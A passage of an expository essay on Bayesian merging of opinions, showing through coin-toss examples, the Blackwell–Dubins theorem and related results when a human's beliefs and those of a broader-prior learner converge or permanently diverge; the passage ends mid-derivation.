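# When a more capable learner's beliefs converge with a human's and when they split

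## Two learners and one stream of evidence

Forecasters who begin with different beliefs and then watch the same events often, but not always, end up making the same forecasts. Probabilists and philosophers call this convergence "merging of opinions". In the case considered here, one forecaster is a human and the other is a learner, perhaps a machine, that takes seriously every possibility the human does and many more. Both see the same endless stream of evidence, and the question is whether they will end up agreeing.

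The hope that two learners who see the same evidence will come to agree has a history in the philosophy of statistics. A Bayesian reasoner starts from a prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing any data, and critics object that two scientists with different priors could draw different conclusions from the same experiment. The usual reply, which Zaffora Blando recounts in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, is that shared evidence washes out the priors. Edwards and colleagues wrote in 1963 that two neighbours' opinions would ordinarily become "nearly indistinguishable". But the theorems behind this reply all require the two priors to be compatible enough to begin with. For a human and a broader learner, this condition can hold in one direction and fail in the other.

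### Priors, conditioning and "almost surely"

Suppose the evidence is an endless series of coin tosses. A prior is then a probability measure over infinite sequences of heads and tails. It gives a probability to every event one could state about the series, from "the third toss is heads" to "heads come up 60 percent of the time in the long run". H is the human's measure and L is the learner's.

We can define a probability measure on infinite sequences of coin tosses by giving one number to each finite history, even though there are uncountably many infinite sequences. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) gives the two rules those numbers must obey: the empty history gets 1, and for any history x, the numbers for "x, then heads" and "x, then tails" add up to the number for x. By a standard theorem, these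 numbers determine the probability of every other event, including events that no finite run of tosses could settle.

Here is the example that will serve throughout. The human thinks the coin has a fixed probability of heads, either 0.5 or 0.6, and H puts half its weight on each. The learner allows nine values, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and L puts 1/9 on each. For a history x with h heads and t tails,

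H(x) = ½ · 0.5^h · 0.5^t + ½ · 0.6^h · 0.4^t,

and L(x) is the average of the nine corresponding terms.

The human and the learner both update by conditioning. After history x, the human's new probability for an event A is H(A | x) = H(A and x) / H(x), and the learner does the same with L. For the coin, each multiplies the weight on every rate by the probability of the latest toss under that rate, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Before the first toss, the human gives heads a probability of 0.55 and the learner gives it 0.5. If the toss lands heads, the human's weights become 5/11 and 6/11, and the human's forecast of heads on the next toss rises to 0.555. The learner's forecast rises to 0.633, because the probability of heads varies far more across the learner's hypotheses than across the human's.

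A weight of zero stays at zero under this procedure, however many tosses come in. Leike (2016) makes the general point in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a hypothesis with prior probability zero has posterior probability zero on any evidence, which is bad if the hypothesis is true.

An event happens almost surely when it has probability one under some measure, and different measures can give the same event very different probabilities. With probabilities computed from H, the long-run frequency of heads is almost surely either 0.5 or 0.6. With probabilities computed from L, the same event has probability 2/9. The measure can also come from the coin instead of anyone's opinion. If the coin has a true rate of 0.6, "almost surely" can mean with probability one under the coin's own chances. Zaffora Blando specifies the measure, stating that consensus is guaranteed with probability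 one "relative to the agents' priors". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* reports a related worry, raised by Gordon Belot in 2013, that convergence theorems of this kind require a Bayesian to be somewhat arrogant.

### How far apart, and in what sense compatible

Total variation distance, written d_n, measures how much H and L disagree after n observations. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event in the whole future, and it runs from 0, for identical forecasts, to 1. In the coin example d_0 is 7/9, or about 0.78. The largest gap is on the event "the long-run frequency is neither 0.5 nor 0.6", to which the learner gives probability 7/9 and the human gives 0. The human's prior is the learner's prior restricted to 0.5 and 0.6 and rescaled, so after any number of tosses d_n equals the weight the learner still puts on the other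 seven rates.

Because d_n covers the whole future, it can be large even when forecasts of the next toss are fairly close. The QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* describes two agents, one certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 and the other certain that it is 0.75. Their forecasts for the next toss always differ by 0.45, but their total variation distance is always 1, because each is sure of a long-run frequency that the other rules out. Merging means that d_n goes to zero, while weak merging requires agreement in the limit only about the next few observations.

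The weaker of the two notions of compatibility that matter here is absolute continuity. H is absolutely continuous with respect to L, written H ≪ L, when every event with probability zero under L also has probability zero under H. Zaffora Blando glosses this as saying that the agent with prior H is at least as dogmatic as the agent with prior L. The human rules out everything the learner rules out, and perhaps more. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem of 1962 assumes this condition. H ≪ L holds in the coin example because an event with probability zero under all nine rates has probability zero under 0.5 and 0.6 in particular.

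Dominance is a stronger condition. L dominates H when there is a fixed number c above zero such that L(x) ≥ c·H(x) for every finite history x, and the largest such c is the dominance constant. For the coin, L(x) is one ninth of the sum of nine terms, and H(x) is half the sum of two of them, the 0.5 term and the 0.6 term. Dropping the other seven terms from L(x) shows that L(x) ≥ (2/9)·H(x) for every history. The constant can't be larger than 2/9, because as a history with 55 percent heads gets longer, those seven terms become negligible compared with the other two, and L(x)/H(x) approaches 2/9.

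The reverse bound fails. For a run of n heads, L gives a probability of at least 0.9^n/9 and H gives at most 0.6^n, so the ratio H(x)/L(x) is at most 9·(2/3)^n. This goes to zero as n grows, so no fixed c > 0 satisfies H(x) ≥ c·L(x) for every x. L is not even absolutely continuous with respect to H, since the event "the long-run frequency is 0.8" has probability 1/9 under L and zero under H. Both measures still give every finite history a positive probability, so nothing the human could see in a lifetime of tosses has probability zero under H.

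An example of Leike's shows that absolute continuity can hold without dominance. Here the human instead gives heads a probability of 2/3 until the first tails appears and treats the coin as fair after that, while the learner treats it as fair from the start. On a run of n heads, the learner's probability divided by the human's is (3/4)^n, which has no positive lower bound, so dominance fails. But the human gives probability 1 to tails eventually appearing, and the ratio stays constant once it does. The ratio falls to zero only on the endless sequence of heads, which the human gives probability zero, so absolute continuity holds.

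Log loss scores a forecast against what happened. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the observation, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. If the first toss is heads, the human's log loss is 0.86 bits and the learner's is 1 bit. The probability a forecaster gives to a whole history is the product of its successive forecasts, so total log loss over a history x is −log H(x) for the human and −log L(x) for the learner. Leike notes that this total is also the length of the code needed to write x down using that forecaster's probabilities.

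Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality L(x) ≥ c·H(x) shows that the learner's total loss can exceed the human's by at most log(1/c). With c = 2/9, that limit is 2.17 bits, or 1.50 nats, for any sequence of tosses, however long.

### What "more capable" means

Here, a learner is more capable than the human when its prior dominates the human's. Every prior dominates itself with c = 1, so the interesting cases are those where the human's prior does not dominate in return. One way to build such a learner is to mix the human's entire prior with other hypotheses, since, as Leike points out, a mixture dominates each of its components. The coin learner is a mixture of this kind, in which H has weight 2/9. Solomonoff's universal prior is the extreme case, a mixture of all computable hypotheses.

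This sense of "capable" is much narrower than the usual one. Both learners condition instantly and without error, and both see every toss and nothing else, so the more capable one is neither faster nor better informed. Economists have studied the opposite arrangement, in which agents share a prior but hold different private information. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives Robert Aumann's classic 1976 result that if such agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. The theorem does not apply here because the two learners have different priors.

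A dominating prior does not guarantee better forecasts. If the coin's true rate is 0.6, the human's opening forecast of 0.55 is closer to it than the learner's 0.5. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the learner's total log loss is still about 2 bits higher than the human's, because its broader prior put less weight near the true rate.

### Two coins

The table gives each party's probability that the next toss is heads, along with d_n, for true rates of 0.6 and 0.8. In each history, the frequency of heads matches the true rate exactly.

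| History | Human's forecast | Learner's forecast | d_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.778 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.499 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.588 | 0.598 | 0.085 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.573 | 0.749 | 0.818 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 0.600 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| 800 heads in 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1.000 |

With the first coin, the human and the more capable learner both settle on a bias of 0.6. The more capable learner takes a little longer because it also has to discard 0.7, which the human never considered. After a hundred tosses, their predictions about all future tosses differ by less than 0.1.

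With the second coin, the learner settles on 0.8 and the human settles, just as firmly, on 0.6. The human's arithmetic is correct. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.5 by 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.8. When four tosses in five are heads, the odds grow by about 11 percent a toss, and after 80 heads in 100 the human is more than 99.99 percent sure of 0.6. Both hypotheses are wrong, but 0.6 fits better than 0.5, and conditioning only compares the hypotheses the human started with. The gap of 0.2 between the two forecasts therefore never closes. By the hundredth toss, the learner's total log loss is about 11 bits lower than the human's, and in the long run the difference grows by 0.13 bits a toss.

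A real person who saw 800 heads in 1,000 tosses would probably reject both hypotheses and start again. Conditioning doesn't include that step, and H gives no occasion for it, because the human never observes anything with zero probability under H. It is therefore reasonable to doubt how well H describes an actual person. The example shows what happens to someone who only conditions.

The split also occurs when the agents allow a continuous range of rates instead of just a few. In QuantEcon's version of this case, one agent spreads belief evenly over all rates between 0 and ½ and the other over all rates between 0 and 1. The broader prior again dominates, with a constant of ½, and d_n again equals the weight the broader agent puts on the rates the narrower one leaves out. QuantEcon simulated 40 coins with rates drawn evenly from the full range. The distance went towards 0 for every coin with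 a rate below ½ and towards 1 for every coin with a rate above it. After 3,000 tosses, the coin furthest from its limit, which had a rate of 0.486, was within 0.0034 of it.

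## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem and who expects agreement

The human's and the learner's beliefs merge on the coin with a rate of 0.6 and split on the coin with a rate of 0.8. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when merging happens. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, thinks this was the first general mathematical result on the subject, but traces the idea at least to Bruno de Finetti. In 1937 de Finetti considered two forecasters of a series of yes-or-no outcomes, each of whom thought the order of the outcomes irrelevant. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that investigators who weigh a finite list of rival hypotheses differently will come to agree on the true one as their shared observations accumulate, provided their initial opinions don't differ too much.

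The theorem grew out of a result about decimal digits that Blackwell published in 1957. The 1962 paper opens with that result, and *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) reproduces pages of the paper. If you draw a number between 0 and 1 from any distribution with a density and reveal its decimal digits one at a time, the digits still hidden come to look like rolls of a fair ten-sided die. Here L is the measure for the fair die, H is the measure for the drawn number, and H ≪ L. Blackwell and Dubins allowed L to be any measure with H ≪ L, and they proved convergence in the much stronger sense of total variation distance.

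### The theorem and its proof

Blackwell and Dubins proved that if H ≪ L, then d_n goes to zero with H-probability one. The proof below mostly follows QuantEcon, and the coin example gives a number to check at each stage.

The ratio Z_n = H(x)/L(x), where x is the history of the first n observations, measures how much more probable the history was for the human than for the learner. Before any toss it is 1. After one toss it is 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 if the coin landed heads and 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 if it landed tails. The learner gives each outcome a probability of one half, so its expected ratio after one toss is still 1. After every history, L's expected next ratio equals the present ratio. This expectation is the sum of the possible next ratios, each multiplied by L's probability for that observation. The L terms for the longer histories cancel, leaving H(x)/L(x).

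Probabilists call a quantity with this property a martingale. We can picture Z_n as the fortune of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets all of it on every toss at the learner's odds, dividing it among the possible outcomes in proportion to the human's probabilities. Each bet is fair under the learner's probabilities.

A martingale that never falls below zero settles down to a limit with probability one. Suppose instead that the gambler's fortune swung between 1 and 2 forever. A second person could buy into it at 1, sell at 2, and repeat this without end, which would turn a series of fair bets into unlimited profit. Call the limit Z. Because H ≪ L, the Radon–Nikodym theorem gives it a second meaning, as the density of H with respect to L. For every event A,

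H(A) = E_L[Z · 1_A],

where E_L is the expectation by L's lights and 1_A is 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. Applied to the event "the sequence begins with x", this equation makes Z_n equal to L's expectation of Z given x. For the coin, Z is 4.5 on every sequence whose long-run frequency of heads is 0.5 or 0.6, because the human's weight of 1/2 on each of those rates is 4.5 times the learner's 1/9. On sequences with any of the other seven frequencies, Z is 0.

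We can now write d_n in terms of Z. After history x, the human's probability for an event A is E_L[Z · 1_A | x]/Z_n, and the learner's is E_L[1_A | x]. Subtracting gives

H(A | x) − L(A | x) = E_L[(Z − Z_n) · 1_A | x] / Z_n.

The difference is largest when A is the event "Z is greater than Z_n", since that event takes in every positive term and no negative one. Given x, the expected value of Z − Z_n is zero, so its positive part accounts for exactly half of the expected absolute value. Therefore

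d_n = E_L[|Z − Z_n| | x] / (2 · Z_n).

Before any toss, Z_0 is 1. L assigns probability 2/9 to |Z − 1| being 3.5 and 7/9 to it being 1, so L's expected value of |Z − 1| is 14/9. Half of that is 7/9, the same d_0 as before.

The numerator goes to zero. The simplest case is when L dominates H, so that neither Z_n nor Z exceeds 1/c. Given x, the variance of Z under L is E_L[Z² | x] − Z_n². Both terms converge to Z² as observations accumulate, so the variance goes to zero. So does the expected absolute deviation, which is at most the square root of the variance. If H ≪ L holds without dominance, Z may be unbounded. QuantEcon handles this by cutting Z off at some height M. The part below M is bounded, so its contribution goes to zero as before. The part above M contributes, in the limit, at most twice the amount by which Z exceeds M. Since Z is finite on almost every sequence, that excess is zero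 once M is large enough.

The denominator Z_n converges to Z, and H gives probability zero to Z being 0. This follows from the equation for H(A), because L's average of Z over sequences where Z is 0 is 0. So H gives probability one to the numerator going to zero while the denominator converges to a positive number, and therefore to d_n going to zero. This completes the proof.

The 1962 paper ends with a caution that the shared record produces agreement, not the passage of time. Before any toss, the human's probability of heads on the millionth toss is 0.55 and the learner's is 0.5. If neither watches the coin, those probabilities never change.

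The theorem also depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Savage's axioms for rational preference do not include this rule. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that without it two agents can satisfy the axioms, hold compatible opinions and still disagree forever. The disagreement comes from priors that mix two measures with the same probabilities for every finite history but different ones for some events that depend on infinitely many observations, so no data could favour one measure over the other. Under countable additivity, two such measures can't exist, because the probabilities of finite histories determine all the others.

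### What the learner expects

The proof uses the human's probabilities only at the end, to rule out Z = 0. The earlier steps also hold with L-probability one, so d_n goes to zero on almost every sequence where Z is positive under L, as under H.

Let S be the event that Z is 0 on the actual sequence. In the coin example, S is the event that the long-run frequency is one of the seven rates the human left out. The human gives S probability 0 at the start and after every history. Under L, the learner's probability for any event almost surely converges to 1 if the event is true and to 0 if it is false. So if S is true, the gap between the learner's and the human's probabilities for S goes to 1, and so does d_n.

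This argument works only if H gives positive probability to every finite history that L allows. If a human is certain that a coin has two tails, their conditional probabilities after the first head are undefined, because conditioning would mean dividing by zero, so d_n is undefined too.

L is therefore certain that the two will end in full agreement or full disagreement about the whole future. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart proved a more general version that does not assume H ≪ L, which they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Any L splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to H, with some weight δ, and a part concentrated on an event that H gives probability zero, with weight 1 − δ. They proved that L gives probability δ to merging and 1 − δ to d_n going to 1. They point out that it would be incoherent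 for L to think that the distance might settle at 0.6 or swing back and forth forever. When H ≪ L, the weight δ is L's probability that Z is positive.

If L dominates H with constant c, the learner's prior probability of merging is at least c. The inequality L(x) ≥ c·H(x) for finite histories x extends to L(A) ≥ c·H(A) for every event A, because the probabilities of finite histories determine those of all other events. Let A be the event that d_n goes to zero. The theorem gives H(A) = 1, so L(A) ≥ c.

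In the coin example, merging happens if the long-run frequency is 0.5 or 0.6. The learner puts probability 1/9 on each, so its probability of merging is 2/9. Before the first toss, then, the human is certain that the two of them will come to agree, while the learner thinks they probably won't. Neither has miscalculated, and both are assessing the same event, because once the two priors are fixed and known, whether d_n goes to zero depends only on how the coin lands.

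The bound is exact here because Z has only one positive value, as happens when the human's prior is the learner's prior restricted to some event and rescaled. If the human instead put 0.9 on a rate of 0.5 and 0.1 on a rate of 0.6, the largest value of Z would rise to 8.1 and c would fall to about 0.12. The learner's probability of merging would still be 2/9, because it depends only on which rates the human allows. The gap between c and the probability of merging can be much larger. In Leike's example of absolute continuity without dominance, no positive c exists, yet the learner is certain of merging, because both forecasters treat the coin as fair after the first tails and the learner is certain that tails will appear.

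Evidence changes the probability that the learner assigns to merging, but not the probability that the human assigns to it. In the table, the frequency of heads again matches a true rate of 0.6 or 0.8.

| History | Z_n | Human's probability of merging | Learner's probability of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 1.00 | 1 | 0.222 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 2.26 | 1 | 0.501 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 4.12 | 1 | 0.915 |
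| 8 heads in 10 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.182 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.0001 |

After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the human still expects the run of heads to even out and is sure that the learner will notice and come to agree, while the learner puts the chance of agreement at about one in ten thousand. More tosses will not reduce the human's certainty, because conditioning never lowers a probability of 1.

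In this example, the learner's probability of merging is always 1 − d_n. With other priors it can be higher but never lower, because the human gives permanent disagreement zero probability, so d_n is at least as large as the probability the learner gives it. In Leike's example, the learner's probability of merging is 1 from the start, although d_0 is well above zero.

### When both expect agreement

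If L ≪ H also holds, the theorem applies with the roles exchanged, so both parties assign probability 1 to merging. Blackwell and Dubins interpreted their result in terms of this case. In the passage Parmigiani reproduces, they consider two people whose opinions agree only about which events have positive probability, and conclude that both are certain their opinions will "become and remain close to each other".

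Savage noticed that the condition is easy to check for evidence like coin tosses, where each measure comes from a prior over a fixed but unknown rate. It is enough to compare the priors. In the running example, L ≪ H fails only because of the seven rates the human leaves out.

The human can repair this by moving one billionth of the prior's total weight to the seven missing rates, divided equally. No event's probability changes by more than a billionth, yet both parties are now certain that their opinions will merge. If four tosses in five land heads, this human will think a rate of 0.8 as likely as 0.6 after about 240 tosses, and will then come to agree with the learner. Absolute continuity therefore does not measure how similar two opinions are. Nielsen and Stewart make the same point with single events, where probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are compatible with absolute continuity but probabilities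 of 0.000001 and 0 are not.

The condition is also necessary. Nielsen and Stewart derive from their law that if one agent is certain of merging with a second, and the second can condition on any finite history the first thinks possible, then the first agent's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the second's. They credit the first proof to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1994. So the learner can be certain of merging with the human only if L ≪ H, which means it gives zero probability to anything the human rules out.

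### Why open minds and enough data do not suffice

Parmigiani summarizes the theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data." Readers often overlook the condition that the agents be "not too opinionated". Nielsen and Stewart quote the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions". They argue that Bayesian rationality does not guarantee this.

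*Understanding the merging of opinions with increasing information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the condition of being "not too opinionated" as agreement about which events are possible. This is correct if "events" includes those that no finite record could settle, such as a long-run frequency of 0.8. Agreeing only about which finite records are possible is not enough, because the human and the learner both give positive probability to every finite run of heads and tails and still split on the second coin.

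Nielsen and Stewart point out that in large enough spaces no probability measure gives positive probability to every possible event, so open-mindedness cannot require this. A prior spread smoothly over all rates from 0 to 1, for example, gives each particular rate probability zero. Every agent who forecasts an infinite sequence has to give many events zero probability, and merging depends on whether the two agents give zero probability to the same events.

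Nielsen and Stewart see no basis for treating absolute continuity as a requirement of rationality, since there is no single measure with respect to which all others are absolutely continuous, and so no obvious standard for everyone to meet. The philosopher John Earman suggested in 1992 that shared judgments about what has zero probability might help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make agreement within a community true by definition, and would not tell us whether actual groups of scientists satisfy the condition. Their reply seems right. When a learner's prior dominates a human's, one direction of the condition holds by construction. That direction makes the human confident of agreement, but it doesn't ensure that the human's prior is a good one.

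The words "with probability one" are also easy to misread. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, stresses that on a Bayesian reading the theorem concerns what one forecaster believes about the two sets of forecasts. It becomes a claim about the world only if H is the process that generates the data, a reading Pomatto and colleagues also describe. In that case L's forecasts of the whole future eventually become accurate. With the second coin, the measure for a rate of 0.8 is absolutely continuous with respect to L but not H, so the learner is the one whose forecasts become accurate.

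Two people can still come to agree when the theorem's condition fails. In QuantEcon's example, two agents with different smooth priors over a coin's rate watch a coin whose rate is exactly 0.65. Both priors give that exact rate probability zero, so the theorem does not cover this coin. The agents' forecasts still merge with each other, because both posteriors come to resemble the same narrow bell curve around the observed frequency.

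A finite amount of shared evidence can move two parties' beliefs further apart even when both are certain they will eventually agree. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who agree that a coin is fair but give some unrelated claim G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Both give probability one half to the event that either the coin lands heads and G is true or it lands tails and G is false. After they see the coin land heads and both condition on it correctly, their probabilities for the event become 0.1 and 0.9.

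Lasting disagreement has a consequence that doesn't depend on anyone's prior. A sceptic can bet against the human at the human's odds, using the learner's probabilities to choose the stakes. After any history x, the sceptic's money has been multiplied by L(x)/H(x), which is 1/Z_n. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, that factor is about 2,300, which is a strong reason to distrust the human's forecasts. Vovk proves a general result of this kind without assuming absolute continuity or that the data come from any probability measure. A sceptic who bets separately against two forecasters has a strategy that guarantees one of two outcomes on every possible sequence: either their forecasts of the whole future converge, or the winnings from at least one of them grow without limit.

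The sceptic follows an explicit strategy. Whenever the two forecasts differ by more than some threshold, the sceptic buys bets from each forecaster that pay most on the outcomes the other considers relatively more likely. In each such round, the geometric mean of the sceptic's two fortunes rises by at least a fixed factor, whatever the outcome. If the forecasts keep differing by that much, at least one fortune must grow without bound, which discredits the forecaster who offered those odds. The sceptic does not need to know in advance which forecaster that will be. Vovk's guarantee is asymptotic and puts no limit on how long the sceptic may have to wait.

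## Degrees and speed of agreement

In the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, merging means coming to agree about the whole infinite future, but most decisions depend on much less. Kalai and Lehrer studied weaker kinds of agreement in *Weak and strong merging of opinions* (1992) to find out when players in endless games settle into equilibrium. Noguchi explains in *Merging with a set of probability measures* (2015) that a player who discounts later payoffs does not need information about the infinitely distant future.

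### Strong, weak and almost weak merging

Strong merging is the kind in the theorem, where d_n goes to zero. Weak merging requires only that, for every fixed k, the largest gap between the two parties' probabilities for events settled by the next k observations goes to zero. Noguchi notes that it is enough to check this for k = 1. Almost weak merging, which Lehrer and Smorodinsky introduced in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, allows these near-term forecasts to differ widely at infinitely many moments, provided that those moments make up a vanishing fraction of all moments. All three definitions require agreement to hold with H-probability one, so they describe what the human expects.

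Weak merging can occur without strong merging. Suppose the human is certain that every toss will land heads, while the learner spreads its prior evenly over all rates of heads from 0 to 1. After n heads in a row, the learner's probability that the next k tosses all land heads is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which approaches 1 for any fixed k. After 1,000 heads, this probability is 0.999 for the next toss and 0.50 for the next 1,000 tosses. But the learner's probability of heads forever is zero after any number of heads, so d_n is always 1. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) uses the same arithmetic for two players who make the same pair of moves in every round of a game, although each gives probability zero to that happening forever.

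Two parties' forecasts of the next observation can converge while their forecasts of the whole future stay as far apart as possible, even if neither party is certain of anything. QuantEcon considers two forecasters of a series of noisy measurements with a standard deviation of 1. One expects every measurement to have a mean of 0, and the other expects the m-th to have a mean of 2/√m. After 100 measurements, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the next one is only about 0.08, and it keeps shrinking. But d_n, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future, stays at 1. The squared differences between the means add up to infinity, so a long enough record would show which forecaster was right. If the second forecaster expects means of 2/m instead, the squared differences have a finite sum, and d_n is about 0.08 after 100 measurements.

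We can adapt an example from Leike to show almost weak merging without weak merging. The human is again certain of heads every time. The learner is too, except at tosses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it gives heads a probability of one half. The gap at those tosses never shrinks, but only 10 of them occur in the first thousand tosses and 20 in the first million.

The condition for each kind of merging concerns the ratio L(x)/H(x) as the history x grows.

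| Kind of merging | What the two must come to agree about | What L(x)/H(x) must do, with H-probability one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every event in the whole future | Stay away from zero in the limit, which is equivalent to H ≪ L |
| Weak | The next few observations | Change by a factor that approaches 1 with each new observation |
| Almost weak | The next few observations, at all but a vanishing fraction of times | Fall more slowly than exponentially, if it falls |

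In the first example, the ratio after n heads is 1/(n + 1). It goes to zero, but each new head changes it by a factor closer to 1. In the last example, the ratio keeps halving, so the second condition fails, but it decays far more slowly than exponentially and is still about one in a million after a million tosses. Each condition guarantees the corresponding kind of merging. Leike also collects partial converses. Weak merging implies that large changes in the ratio become improbable, and almost weak merging implies the third condition if the learner's probability for what actually happens never becomes negligible compared with the human's.

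A single learner can merge weakly with many more humans than it can merge with strongly. Noguchi shows that one prior can merge weakly with every coin of fixed rate, and even with every process in which the next outcome depends on some fixed number of recent ones. No prior can merge strongly with every fixed-rate coin, because it would have to give positive probability to each exact long-run frequency, and a probability measure can do this for only countably many of them. Weak merging has limits too. Noguchi proves that for any prior there is a countable list of rules, each sorting histories into finitely many classes, such that the prior can learn a process only if, for any desired accuracy, the process's next-step probabilities eventually follow one of these rules to that accuracy.

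### The same decisions from different beliefs

Two forecasters can make the same decision every time without merging in any of these senses. In another of Leike's examples, one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 1/3 and the other always gives it 1/4. If they have to predict each toss, both always predict tails, so they make the same mistakes on every sequence. But their probabilities for heads always differ by 1/12, and d_n is always 1.

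The two forecasters differ in log loss. If the coin's rate is 1/3, the second loses on average about 0.025 bits more per toss, or 25 bits over a thousand tosses. Their decisions can also differ when the stakes change. If a ticket that pays a dollar on heads sells for 30 cents, the first forecaster should buy it and the second should not.

The running example has the same feature. When the coin's rate is 0.8, the human's forecast of heads always lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so the human calls heads every time. The learner also calls heads whenever it has seen more heads than tails. Someone who compared only their calls would see almost perfect agreement, even though d_n goes to 1.

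Weak merging leads the human and the learner to make the same calls if the human's forecasts stay at least a fixed distance from one half. Near one half, even close forecasts can produce opposite calls, as 0.499 and 0.501 do, though each party then expects to lose very little by making the other's call.

### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with the truth

Two parties' beliefs can merge even when both are wrong. Suppose the coin's true rate of heads is 0.57, which neither the human nor the learner considers. Both will become certain of 0.6 because it fits the record better than any other rate they allow. Then d_n goes to zero, but both continue to overestimate the chance of heads by 0.03.

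With smooth priors, the errors are subtler. In QuantEcon's example of the coin that lands heads at a rate of 0.65, one agent has a Beta(1,8) prior, which strongly favours low rates and gives heads a probability of 0.11 on the first toss. The other has the opposite prior, Beta(8,1), which gives heads a probability of 0.89. Their forecasts merge strongly with each other, as the previous section explained. Both forecasts of the next toss also converge to 0.65, so each agent's forecasts merge weakly with the true law.

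But neither agent ever merges strongly with the true law. The event "the long-run frequency is exactly 0.65" has probability one under that law but probability zero under either agent's beliefs, at the start and after any number of tosses. The total variation distance between each agent's forecast and the true law is therefore always 1, even as the distance between the two agents' forecasts goes to zero.

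This failure matters less than a distance of 1 suggests, because the distance comes entirely from events that no finite record of tosses can settle. Sandroni points out that an agent could move an arbitrarily small amount of prior probability onto the true rate and make almost the same near-term forecasts as before. The altered prior satisfies absolute continuity, so it merges strongly with the true law. Someone who cares only about the next thousand tosses has little reason to prefer one prior to the other.

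### How long agreement takes

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't specify how fast beliefs converge. Suppose an agent puts one billionth of its prior on a coin's rate of heads being exactly 0.65 and spreads the rest evenly between 0 and 1. If the frequency of heads stays at 0.65, the agent will need about 1.4 billion billion tosses to think the exact rate as likely as all the others together. In the previous section, a human who moved one billionth of the prior onto seven missing rates needed only about 240 tosses to think 0.8 as likely as 0.6. The agent needs far more because the alternatives include rates arbitrarily close to 0.65, so the odds grow only in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. The human's odds grew exponentially because the evidence had to separate two distinct rates.

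Merging can be slow with ordinary smooth priors. On one path of tosses of the 0.65 coin in QuantEcon's simulation, the distance between the two agents fell from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 tosses, when their forecasts of the next toss differed by only about 0.01. After n tosses, each agent's beliefs about the rate form a bell curve with a width proportional to 1/√n, and the centres of the two curves are 7/(n + 9) apart. The distance is therefore roughly 5.85/√n for this coin and would take about 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01. In the running example with a true rate of 0.6, d_n eventually halves about every 31 tosses, because the learner only has to rule out a few separate rates.

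The theorem does not cover the 0.65 coin, so QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins with rates drawn from the first agent's prior, as the theorem requires. The average distance was 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000, when about a third of the coins were still at 0.30 or above. The five coins slowest to converge all had rates below 0.004, where the second agent's prior has almost no weight.

The distance need not fall steadily, and the human may even expect the next observation to increase it. QuantEcon gives an example with a hidden number from 1 to 5. The learner gives each number a probability of 1/5. The human rules out 1, gives 5 a probability of 2/5, and agrees with the learner on 2, 3 and 4. The initial distance is 0.200, the gap in their probabilities for 5.

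The first observation reveals whether the number is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}:

- If it is in {1, 2}, the human becomes certain of 2 while the learner is split evenly between 1 and 2, so the distance is 1/2. H gives this case a probability of 1/5.
- If it is in {3, 4, 5}, the human gives 5 a probability of 1/2 and the learner gives it 1/3, so the distance is 1/6. H gives this case a probability of 4/5.

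Under H's beliefs, the expected distance after the observation is 1/5 · 1/2 + 4/5 · 1/6 = 0.233. Under L's beliefs it is 0.300, because L gives the first case a probability of 2/5. A second observation reveals the number, and the human is certain that this will end the disagreement. A growing gap is therefore weak evidence that two parties will never agree. Such an increase isn't inevitable, though. With the two Beta priors, QuantEcon checked every possible count of heads over the first 400 tosses and found that the expected distance always fell.

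Forecasts of the next observation do have a general rate of convergence. *The speed of rational learning* (1999) proves that if H ≪ L, the gap between the two forecasts shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, except at a vanishing fraction of times. Conversely, if the gap shrinks as fast as 1/n, absolute continuity must hold.

### What dominance adds

If L also dominates H, we can bound their total disagreement about next observations. The learner's excess log loss over all time, in expectation under H, is at most ln(1/c).

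The proof starts from the limit in the first section: the learner's total log loss exceeds the human's by ln(H(x)/L(x)), which is at most ln(1/c) for every history x. The expected excess after n observations therefore satisfies

E_H[ln(H(x)/L(x))] ≤ ln(1/c),

where E_H is the expectation by H's lights. The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound holds however long the two watch.

We can also split the total into one term for each observation. After history x, the human expects the learner's excess loss on the next observation to be

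D(x) = Σ H(a | x) · ln(H(a | x)/L(a | x)),

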